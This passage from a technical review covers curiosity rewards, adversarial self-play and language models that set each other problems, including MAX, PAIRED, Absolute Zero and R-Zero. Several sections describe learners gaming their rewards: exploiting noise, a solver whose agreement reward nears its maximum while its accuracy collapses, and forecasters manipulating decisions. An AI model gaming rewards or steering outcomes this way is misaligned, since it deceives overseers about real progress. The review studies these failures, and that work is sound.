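For images, computing these entropies is impractical. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use the variance of the predictions instead. With $K$ models that predict $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and an average prediction $\bar f$, the reward is

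$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert f_k - \bar f\rVert^2 .$$

If heads is 1 and tails is 0, every model eventually predicts 0.5 for a fair coin. The squared error stays at 0.25, but the variance across the models' predictions, which is the reward, falls to zero. For an untested action, five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.08.

Noise stops earning a reward only after the models have trained on enough of it. If each model trains on its own $n$ coin tosses and predicts their average, the expected variance of their predictions is roughly $0.25/n$. After three tosses, the coin's reward is about the same as the untested action's, and after 100 it is 0.0025.

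### Mazes, games and a robot arm

Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which the agent can move left or right. In about half the states, the effects of the two actions are swapped. MAX had tried every possible move after about 15 episodes, while two established methods had tried only 40 percent of them after 60 episodes. The comparison was not quite even, because the other two methods also had to collect an external reward.

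The experimenters then added a random trap at the left end, next to the starting state. An agent in the trap stays there or leaves with equal odds, whatever it does. MAX still explored the chain but took longer. Its models had been trained on different results for the same action, so their predictions for the trap disagreed, and this drew the agent away from the unexplored states on the right.

A simulated four-legged robot controlled by MAX reached the far end of a U-shaped maze in 40 episodes. Explorers that measured novelty only after a visit had gone about halfway by then. One of these was rewarded for the same kind of disagreement as MAX, so planning ahead mattered as well as the reward. None of the methods produced models good enough to plan tasks in this maze.

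Pathak and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also worked better than prediction error in the maze with the noisy television, but the two did about equally well without the television.

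A real robot arm then practiced with 20 objects and no external reward. After 700 interactions, it touched previously unseen objects in about 67 percent of its attempts, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for an arm that had learned from prediction error. The gap between 67 and 1 percent can't be attributed to the rewards alone, because the training methods also differed. The disagreement reward can be differentiated directly, and the first arm learned from those gradients, while the prediction-error arm used ordinary reinforcement learning. In simulation, switching from reinforcement learning to direct gradients sped up learning about tenfold with the same disagreement reward.

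Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined disagreement with planning from images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, has a world model that compresses each image into a short internal state and can predict long sequences of these states. Five small networks predict the features of the next image, and the agent practices on the predicted sequences to find states where the networks disagree. The agent explored for 3.5 million steps without any task. The experimenters then gave it a reward function, and it learned the task entirely in its world model. The scores below are out of 1,000 on simulated control tasks.

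| Task | Disagreement | Prediction error | Random actions | Task reward from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |

Disagreement beat prediction error on 12 of the 20 tasks and lost on the other eight. Half of its average lead came from the pendulum. These environments contain little noise, so they don't test the main advantage of disagreement.

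A second comparison covered eight tasks and gave each agent some practice with the task reward. Plan2Explore averaged 644 and the prediction-error agent 538. A disagreement agent that could plan at most one step beyond its past experience averaged only 259. The prediction-error agent could plan ahead, so on these tasks planning mattered more than the choice between the two rewards. But planning alone was not enough, since a version of MAX adapted to images reached only 210.

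### When all the models are wrong

The members of an ensemble can't disagree about a mistake they all share, just as the 1997 modules could not bet on one. If two models both give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the object always goes right, the reward is zero. Starting the members from different weights gives them different errors only where the data fit more than one prediction.

In recent systems, the ensemble members also have much in common. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives two reasons for attaching an ensemble of small predictors to one world model instead of training several world models. Each full model would have to predict internal states that keep changing during training, and several large models would take too much computation. But small predictors that share one world model also miss whatever it leaves out.

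Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested such an ensemble on the kind of world model that Plan2Explore uses. They started imagined sequences of 50 steps from unfamiliar states and compared them with a simulator. The five predictors disagreed at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the robot's imagined position kept growing. The imagined sequences had drifted back towards familiar states. Their predicted reward was also higher than the reward the same actions earned in the simulator.

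Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a related problem when the environment changes. Their three predictors received features that a fixed network had extracted from images of a simulated arm pushing a block. Making the floor slippery raised the error in the block's predicted position to 2.79 times its usual value, but lowered the predictors' disagreement to 0.77 times its usual value. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times.

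To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak removed all visible motion from the input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this hardly changed the error of the original, fully trained predictor. The predictor had evidently never learned to use the block's motion, probably because every training example had the same friction. Models that ignore motion have no basis for different forecasts about a sliding block, so Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, though they did not test one. They used only one task, and their three predictors had only about 5 percent of the original's training.

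In Khan and Šiljak's study, unlike the other, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, so the drift towards familiar states may be specific to the other kind of world model. Neither study rewarded an explorer for disagreement, so they don't show how much exploration suffers. But they suggest that an explorer could pass over a slippery floor it should investigate.

Prediction error did rise on the slippery floor, but returning to the 1990 reward would bring back the problem of noise. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), agents play Mastermind, guessing a hidden color code from hints. In noisy versions of Mastermind and another game, Alchemy, agents with a plain surprise reward did worse than a random baseline, while two other intrinsic rewards remained effective.

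### Real bets on other people's questions

Explicit competition between forecasters has returned in work that is not about curiosity. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studies forecasters who advise a decision-maker and might push for the action whose result is easiest to predict. He proves that a zero-sum contest between them removes this incentive. In a toy environment, training on that contest improved accuracy and could undo manipulation the forecasters had already learned. This supports using zero-sum rewards to discourage forecasters from steering decisions, but the decision-maker, rather than the forecasters, asks all the questions.

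The nearest thing to the 1997 bets at scale comes from Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Several language models each give a forecast and a stake $w$, and a small network learns the stake from the model's internal activity. If a model's forecast scores $S$ and the other models set a baseline of $B$, it receives

$$w\,(S - B - c\,w),$$

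where $c$ is a positive constant. A model that expects to beat the baseline by $A$ does best with a stake of $A/(2c)$, and one that expects to fall short should stake nothing. With $c = 0.5$, an expected advantage of 0.2 justifies a stake of 0.2. The stakes then serve as weights when the system combines the forecasts. On medical, scientific and general exam questions and a forecasting benchmark, the combined forecasts matched those of methods with central control.

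Staking nothing resembles a veto, except that the question is still asked. The payments also need not sum to zero, so the organizer may lose a limited amount. More importantly, the questions come from existing benchmarks, so the models cannot look for something that would surprise the others.

Two other recent systems each resemble the 1997 design in one respect. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes agents that are rewarded most when their own confident predictions are wrong, but they don't bet against an opponent. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents problems and solves them, and receives a separate reward for each role.

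| System | Who proposes | Who predicts | Can a predictor refuse? | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 modules | Both modules | Both modules | Yes | Being right when the other is wrong |
| Herrmann and colleagues, force field | Controller | World model | No | The model's error |
| MAX and Plan2Explore | Explorer | Several models | No | Disagreement before the result |
| Luo and colleagues | Nobody, since the questions are given | Each language model | Yes, by staking nothing | A better forecast than the others' |

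No arXiv preprint appears to describe a neural system in which both sides propose experiments and bet on them, and either can refuse. A thesis or a paper published elsewhere may describe one. If not, Schmidhuber's small simulations are still the only test of the complete design.

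## What happens when two policies compete over surprise or difficulty?

The predictors in MAX and similar systems cannot influence what happens next. If both learners can act, one can put the other in a difficult situation or set it a task, and the other can respond by changing the world as well as its predictions. Researchers have built games in which two policies compete over how surprising the agent's observations are, and games in which a proposer sets tasks for a solver. None of these games includes a veto, so they need other rules to stop a learner from earning reward through noise or impossible tasks.

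### Two policies in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps and tries to leave the agent somewhere surprising. The Control policy then takes over and tries to return the agent to somewhere predictable.

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a density model gives to an observation $o$. The model, $p_\theta$, estimates how common each observation has been so far in the episode. At each step of its turn, Control receives

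$$r = \ln p_\theta(o).$$

Explore receives the negative of Control's total, credited to the last step before Control took over, so the game is zero-sum. If 16 observations count and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, Control loses 11 and Explore gains 11. If the model gives each a probability of 0.01, the loss and gain are both 74. In practice, only the second half of Control's turn counts, which gives Control time to pass through surprising places on its way to a calm one.

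The density model counts observations but does not predict their order. A lamp that alternates between red and green is therefore as surprising as one that shows either color at random, even though a simple rule predicts the first lamp perfectly. Control gains nothing by discovering that rule, but it gains by finding the switch that turns the lamp off. The regularities it learns are about the effects of its own actions.

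### How escaping from noise makes it worthless

The average surprise is at least as large as the entropy of the observations, and equals it when the model matches their true frequencies. Now assume that no two states of the world ever produce the same observation. If the agent spends a share $d(s)$ of its time in state $s$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(o) = \sum_s d(s)\,H(o\,|\,s) + H(s).$$

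The first part, emission entropy, measures how random the observations are within each state. The second, state entropy, measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states.

Imagine ten rooms. Nine are quiet, each with its own unchanging appearance, and the tenth shows a random picture from about 148 equally likely ones, which gives it an emission entropy of 5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). An agent that maximizes $H(o)$ should divide its time in proportion to $e^{H(o|s)}$, so its share in the noisy room is

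$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx \frac{148.4}{157.4} \approx 94\%.$$

This gives a total entropy of 5.06 nats, compared with 2.80 if the agent visited all ten rooms equally. An agent that minimizes $H(o)$ explores no better, because it stays in one quiet room.

With two policies, Explore can still take the agent to the noisy room, but Control can leave before the room's observations count. Explore then gets no reward from the pictures. It can increase the state entropy only by making Control end up in different quiet rooms. If Control ended up in all nine equally often, the entropy would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ nats.

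Fickinger and colleagues prove a coverage theorem based on this argument. They call a state a dark room if its emission entropy is the lowest in the environment. As well as assuming that no two states look alike, they assume the following for a Control turn of $T$ steps:

- Every state has a dark room within $T$ steps, in both directions.
- From every state, Control can be certain of reaching a dark room in exactly $T$ steps.
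- If the agent can reach a dark room from a state within $T$ steps, it can also return within $T$ steps.

Under these conditions, optimal play ensures that every state is within $T$ steps of one the agent visits. This is much weaker than visiting every state. If Control can reach the same quiet room from all the others, it will go there every time, and visiting that one room is enough to satisfy the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that Explore can choose any starting state for Control, but in practice Explore has to reach that state from wherever Control stopped.

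The assumptions are also hard to meet. In the test environments, the agent sees only a small window of nearby tiles, so two empty rooms can look identical. Explore would then gain nothing by moving the agent from one to the other. If Control can't escape a noisy place in time, Explore can again gain by leading the agent there.

### What Explore and Control learned

The first experiments used grid worlds with rooms that were either empty or full of lights that changed color at random. Some had switches that stopped the lights. The two policies alternated every 32 steps in episodes of 128 steps. Fickinger and colleagues compared the pair with an agent rewarded for novelty, an agent called SMiRL that only minimizes surprise, and asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets tasks for another.

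Adversarial Surprise visited more rooms than the novelty agent, SMiRL, or asymmetric self-play, both over all of training and within single episodes. The lights distracted the novelty agent, while SMiRL preferred the empty rooms. Neither the novelty agent nor asymmetric self-play learned to use the switches. Adversarial Surprise used them about as often as SMiRL, and more often when the experimenters cleared the density model after each pair of turns. The paper plots these results but gives no scores in the text.

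The competition developed in stages in a smaller world, which had a noisy room and a dark room with a door between them. In each episode, Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Control first learned to walk to the dark room. Explore learned to take the agent back to the point in the noisy room farthest from the door, so that Control could not get out before its observations counted. Control then learned to use its first turn to lock the agent in the dark room.

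Each new behavior was a response to the previous one, which is good evidence that competition drove the learning. But Explore succeeded by finding noise that Control could not escape in time, so the protection against noise depends on the length of the turns. The most advanced skill the pair learned was keeping the agent in one room, which is surprising for a method meant to produce exploration.

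The experimenters also trained agents on four Atari games and a scenario from the video game Doom without showing them the game score. Adversarial Surprise generally earned more points than its rivals, although SMiRL also did well in *Freeway*, where avoiding surprise mostly means not being hit by cars. However, they ran each method six times and compared only the best three runs, so the comparison shows how well each method can do but not how reliably. If scores are normally distributed, selecting runs this way raises the average by about 0.7 standard deviations, which favors methods whose scores vary more between runs.

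### Can one learner do both jobs?

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, consider the adversarial game prone to unstable training. They replace it with a single agent that decides before each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. The agent judges its choice by how far the entropy $H$ of the states it visited differs from that of a randomly acting agent:

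$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right| .$$

A large difference in either direction suggests that the agent has some control over its surroundings. A standard algorithm for such choices then favors the option with the higher average $f$ but occasionally tries the other.

In a maze where nothing moved, a surprise-seeking agent found the goal, while a surprise-avoiding agent stood still. In a field of moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them and the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. The adaptive agent could behave like whichever of the two suited the environment. But in a small butterfly field, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, so $f$ did little to help the agent choose between them. Hugessen and colleagues compared their agent with single-objective agents, an agent trained on the external reward and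 a random agent. They did not compare it directly with Adversarial Surprise, so it is unclear how much instability harms the two-policy game.

Two policies can also compete over the actions themselves. In adversarially guided actor-critic, which Yannis Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduced in 2021, a second network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities, and the agent earns a bonus for departing from the prediction. The bonus is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to its action, minus the logarithm of the predicted probability. Choosing actions at random earns nothing on average once the second network predicts the probabilities correctly. The agent must keep changing its behavior to keep earning the bonus, but the changes need not reveal anything about the world.

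### Is another learner a better source of surprise?

Another learner keeps changing, so it might seem to offer an endless supply of surprises. *Wanting to be Understood* tests whether curious agents come to prefer each other's company. Two simulated agents move around a circle and feel a signal when they cross each other, a fixed object or the other's "shadow", a point that moves with the other agent but feels nothing. Each agent has a network that predicts whether the next step will bring a crossing. If the network makes a prediction with confidence $p$, the agent's reward is

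$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ p^n & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

With $n = 2$, the agent receives a reward of 0.90 when its network makes a wrong prediction at 95 percent confidence, and 0.05 when that prediction is right. The agent therefore looks for situations where its network predicts confidently and tries to make those predictions wrong.

Over five runs, this reward produced no lasting preference for the other agent, although in a typical run the agents strongly preferred each other for a short time early in training. The agents would make a predictable crossing, move away and return to repeat it. The paper attributes this to the limits of any predictor, which a policy can find with a fixed object as easily as with a partner. Rewards for imitating or influencing each other did lead the agents to spend most of their crossings together. These results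 cast doubt on the hope that surprise alone will keep two learners interested in each other.

The formula also rewards noise. If the network's confidence is accurate, the average reward is $(1-p)(p+p^n)$. With $n = 2$, a fair coin yields an average reward of 0.375 per toss, about four times as much as an event that the network predicts correctly 95 percent of the time. The circle contained no random object that could have revealed this problem.

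### Setting tasks by demonstration

In the other family of games, a proposer earns reward by finding tasks that are hard for a solver. The obvious way to cheat is to set impossible tasks. Asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, prevents this by making the proposer do each task first. The proposer, Alice, and the solver, Bob, control the same body. Alice acts for $t_A$ steps and stops. If the environment can be reset, Bob starts where Alice started and must reach the state where Alice stopped. If actions are reversible, Bob can instead have the task of undoing what Alice did. If Bob takes $t_B$ steps, the rewards are, apart from a scaling factor,

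$$R_B = -t_B, \qquad R_A = \max(0,\ t_B - t_A).$$

If Bob fails, $t_B$ is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. In an episode of 80 steps, a task that takes Alice 10 steps and that Bob fails earns Alice 60, while one that takes her 30 steps earns only 20. Alice does best with the quickest tasks that Bob can't do, which are probably only slightly beyond his ability.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, deterministic world, the game can reach equilibrium only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. Alice can't earn any reward at equilibrium, because that would mean Bob was slower than her on some task and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task she never sets, she could start earning reward by setting it. The argument also assumes that episodes can start in any state and that the environment can be reset or reversed perfectly.

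The argument fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a lamp turns one of ten colors at random each time someone presses its switch. Alice presses once and stops, and Bob needs about ten presses to match the color. Alice earns about 9 from this task however long Bob trains, and Bob can learn nothing from it. Fickinger and colleagues describe the same failure in their rooms with flashing lights, where Alice could easily produce random goals that Bob could not repeat.

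The method worked well in settings without much randomness. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, it did about as well as two established exploration methods, while training on the task alone failed. In part of the strategy game StarCraft, an agent trained with self-play learned to produce soldiers much faster than one trained on the task alone, and its final performance was better than that of an agent with a novelty bonus. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted only the steps spent practicing the final task, not those spent in self-play. In one experiment with a simulated swimming worm, self-play made up 75 percent of the steps, so the agent needed four times as much interaction as they counted.

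### Learning from the proposer's solution

At OpenAI, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice rearranges objects on a table, and Bob must recreate the arrangement from the same starting position. Alice receives a reward of 5 if Bob fails and 0 if Bob succeeds. She also gains 1 for a valid goal and loses 3 for leaving objects outside a permitted area. A goal is invalid if nothing has moved or something has fallen off the table.

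This reward has no term for Alice's time, so it does not encourage Alice to choose simple tasks. Instead, Bob gets help with difficult tasks by also training, after each failure, to imitate the actions Alice took. This resembles the 1997 rule of copying the winner onto the loser, but Bob copies only one solution and keeps everything else it has learned.

Without imitation, Bob failed completely at every test task, but with it, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training specifically for those tests. Agents trained directly on the test tasks, with hand-designed schedules of increasing difficulty, never learned to lift or stack blocks. Alice also invented goals the experimenters had not thought of, such as a tower that the arm had to hold in balance.

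A demonstration is only useful if Alice's actions caused the result. Alice may reach an arrangement by accident or by a roundabout route, so Bob imitates Alice's solutions only for goals that Bob failed to reach. Removing this filter made learning to flip blocks noticeably less stable. The method depends on resetting the world exactly, which is why Plappert and colleagues trained only in simulation.

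### Penalizing the proposer for failures

A proposer that only names goals needs no reset, but it may name impossible goals. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty to discourage this. A teacher picks a tile in a grid world, and a student has to change what is on it, for example by moving there, opening a door or picking up a key. The teacher receives 0.7 if the student succeeds after at least $t^*$ steps, and loses 0.3 if the student succeeds sooner or fails.

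If the student has a probability $q$ of succeeding slowly enough, the teacher's average reward is

$$0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3 .$$

A goal is therefore worth setting only if $q$ is above 30 percent. The threshold $t^*$ rises by one step whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row, taking longer than $t^*$ each time, so goals have to become harder as the student improves.

This game is not zero-sum, since both learners gain when the student reaches a goal slowly. A tile that changed by itself after a long wait would let both collect reward without learning anything, at least until $t^*$ exceeded the wait. The student gains nothing by delaying on other goals, because its reward falls with each step.

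Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks with locked doors, hidden keys and other obstacles. It did about as well as the best novelty methods on the three easier tasks. On the three harder ones it scored 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while the best rival scored 0.23 on the first and zero on the other two. Results varied a lot between the five runs of each task. On the hardest task, one run scoring 0.85 and four scoring zero would produce the reported mean of 0.17 and standard deviation of 0.34. Asymmetric self-play scored zero on all six tasks, though the experimenters tested only the version in which Bob reverses Alice's actions.

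The teacher also received the external reward whenever the student solved the actual task, so these scores don't show what the two would discover without that reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) keeps the teacher's reward rule but replaces the tiles with goals described in words.

### A second solver as a test of feasibility

PAIRED, a method from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, lets the proposer design the whole environment. An adversary places the walls, the starting point and the goal of a maze. Two solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try to reach the goal. With $U_A$ as the antagonist's score and $U_P$ as the protagonist's, the adversary's reward is the regret,

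$$\text{regret} = U_A - U_P .$$

Like the adversary, the antagonist learns to increase the difference between its score and the protagonist's, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. In a maze with no route to the goal, both solvers score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve better than the protagonist can. If faster solutions score more, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve.

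Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret at an equilibrium where the adversary and the antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together. Training them separately may not reach such an equilibrium. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can cross a spiral maze, the adversary gains nothing by building one, and without spiral mazes the antagonist can't learn to cross them. When the adversary and the antagonist can change their strategies only individually, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, and both may do badly.

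PAIRED's regret estimate can also reward luck. PAIRED runs both solvers several times in each maze and subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. Suppose the two solvers are equally good, and each reaches the goal in half its runs, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. With four runs each, the antagonist has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 although the true regret is zero. Dennis and colleagues found that this estimate made the reward less noisy and more accurate at identifying hard but solvable mazes. That may justify using it in a deterministic maze, but it would be risky where the outcome depends on chance.

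The experimenters tested the protagonist on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials for each.

| Training mazes chosen by | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| An adversary that only lowers the solver's score | 10% | 0% |
| Chance | 0% | 0% |

An adversary rewarded only for the solver's failure tends to build impossible mazes, which explains its poor results. Such an adversary also drove a simulated hopping robot's reward to zero for the rest of training once the experimenters stopped limiting the forces the adversary could apply, while PAIRED kept the task feasible.

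PAIRED discovers only which mazes to practice on. It still needs an external reward, because a designer has to specify what counts as success in a maze.

### The same tasks under different rules

The differences between these rules are easiest to see when the proposers set the same tasks. Suppose an episode lasts up to 80 steps, AMIGo's threshold is 20, and a solver in PAIRED scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the versions with Alice and Bob, the environment resets after Alice's turn. The proposers then earn the following amounts, which are not comparable between columns.

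| Task | Asymmetric self-play | Robot arm | AMIGo | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver succeeds in 5 steps, the fastest possible | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Solver takes 40 steps, but 10 are enough | 30 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Solver fails, but the proposer or second solver succeeds in 10 | 60 | 6 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Nobody can do it | Alice can't set it | Alice can't set it | −0.3 | 0 |
| Alice succeeds by luck in 10 steps, and the solver fails | 60 | 6 | −0.3 | 0 on average, using true regret |

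AMIGo avoids impossible tasks by penalizing every task the solver can't do yet, including those it could have learned from a demonstration. A demonstration allows harder tasks, but it shows only that something happened once. Making Alice reach the same state twice before Bob tries would exclude nine out of ten tasks with the random lamp, but it would also make turns longer.

All these rules reward or penalize the proposer only after it has set the task, and most require the solver to try it first. The veto in the 1997 system would reject a bet on the lamp before anyone pressed the switch, provided both learners already knew the odds.

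## Does the scheme work for language models that set each other problems?

Language models that train on problems they invent get better at mathematics and programming at first, but in long runs most of them level off, and some end up worse than they began. How long the improvement lasts depends largely on where the right answers come from.

Training starts from a base model, a network that has been pretrained to continue text from a huge collection of documents. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, makes several attempts at each one. In some systems a single copy plays both roles with different instructions. Reinforcement learning then makes the attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely. If all attempts score the same, the solver learns nothing from that problem. The proposer earns its reward for writing problems of suitable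 difficulty.

In a maze, the environment shows whether the solver has reached the goal. A problem in words has no such test, so language models that set each other problems need another way to check answers. Researchers have used program interpreters, majority votes, proof checkers and documents.

### Running the program to get the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver, which is the same model, then has to either predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

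A problem counts only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain system packages and gives the same output on two runs. The last condition is meant to exclude random programs, but two runs are a weak test, since a program that printed the result of a fair coin toss would pass half the time.

If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

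This formula gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver almost never gets right, although the paper describes problems of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded. A single success proves that the problem is feasible, which PAIRED used a second solver to establish.

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The only example the researchers supplied was a function that returns its input. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter programming version on nine programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off after about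 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained when trained on human-selected problems.

### Letting the solver vote

An interpreter can't mark a question such as "How many ways can five people sit around a table?" Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the need for one by letting the solver's most common answer count as correct. Their proposer and solver start as copies of one model and then train separately, in rounds:

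1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. The system keeps the questions on which between three and seven answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps to give the most common answer to the remaining questions.

If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

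$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before this penalty, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Share of answers that count as right | *Absolute Zero* | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

(In R-Zero the share can't actually be zero, because the most common answer always matches itself.)

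The larger difference is that the system picks the "right" answer from the solver's own answers. Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10. Five of the solver's answers are "8", which leaves out the end points, and five are "10", which includes them. The proposer receives the full reward of 1. If the system treats "8" as the winner, the solver learns to say "8" every time. It has learned a convention but nothing about numbers, and the proposer can do the same with the next ambiguous question. Asking how a hidden coin landed would earn the proposer the same reward, so the noisy-TV problem also arises with verbal questions. The filter removes questions whose answers scatter widely, but it keeps those whose answers split evenly between two options.

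R-Zero improved its models at first. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller gain, 6.5 points.) The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 53.7. In the fourth round, Qwen3-4B's performance dropped sharply. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had already peaked after the first round. Larger models began to decline later, but every model that Huang and colleagues followed for long enough got worse.

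The labels got worse too. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o to check the answers that had won the vote. The share judged correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The questions were getting harder over the same period. The first-round solver correctly answered 59 percent of first-round questions but only 47 percent of third-round questions.

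Bad labels can't fully explain the decline. In a separate count, with Google's Gemini as the judge, the smallest model began to decline when 71 percent of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model performed best when only 49 percent were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on its own output also makes a model less varied and strengthens its existing biases. A version in which one model set the questions and answered them, with no partner to expose its mistakes, supports this. It peaked after the first round, and by the fourth only 34 percent of its labels were right, compared with 42 percent for separate models.

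The problems that R-Zero's proposer sets seem to lose variety quickly. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver levels off.

### Keeping out questions without a definite answer

Most attempts to prevent collapse have changed the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of which questions enter the training data matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B for up to 700 steps to predict the outputs of Python programs that it had proposed itself. In some runs, a gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice, as in *Absolute Zero*. In others, the gate admitted anything that the system could read as a program. They rewarded the solver either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

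They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators. Every accepted expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, and the language could not have been in the model's pretraining data. The table shows accuracy on test problems, with ranges across different rewards for the proposer.

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python programs | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 14% | 53% |
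| True output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | No | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | No | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the gate, a solver trained without correct answers did nearly as well as one trained with them. Without the gate, the solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same answer in all 16 attempts at a problem, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum but its accuracy was close to zero. It could not recover because identical attempts get the same score, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Ambiguous programs made this worse because agreement was easiest to increase on them.

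The Python runs collapsed even when the true output was rewarded, but for a different reason. The proposer filled the training data with programs whose output varied from run to run, for instance because it depended on how Python displays a decimal number. This kind of collapse did not happen in the toy language, where such programs can't exist. So the important condition seems to be that each question has one definite answer. The 1997 modules met this condition by agreeing on a program and a test before they bet.

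The result doesn't show that a model can do without outside checks, since the gate relies on the interpreter. Pu and colleagues also didn't test R-Zero, whose questions are in words and have no equivalent of running a program twice, but their explanation fits R-Zero's decline.

When the gate let through even 5 percent of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65 percent when the gate let through 20 percent of the faulty programs, but only 0.4 percent when it let through 40 percent, so a designer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem very late.

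A strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stalled. In the run that rewarded true outputs, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly by practicing on stored problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1 percent of proposals entered the data, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty. Starting the 5 percent leak of faulty programs after step 150 did not help. Accuracy at step 500 was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent with the strict gate.

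These experiments used one small model and two kinds of reward for the solver, which is too little evidence to establish that "no reward is sufficient." Even so, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws on *Survive or Collapse* when it describes collapse as the default outcome of self-play if either the data or the reward is no longer grounded in reality.

### Inventing theorems

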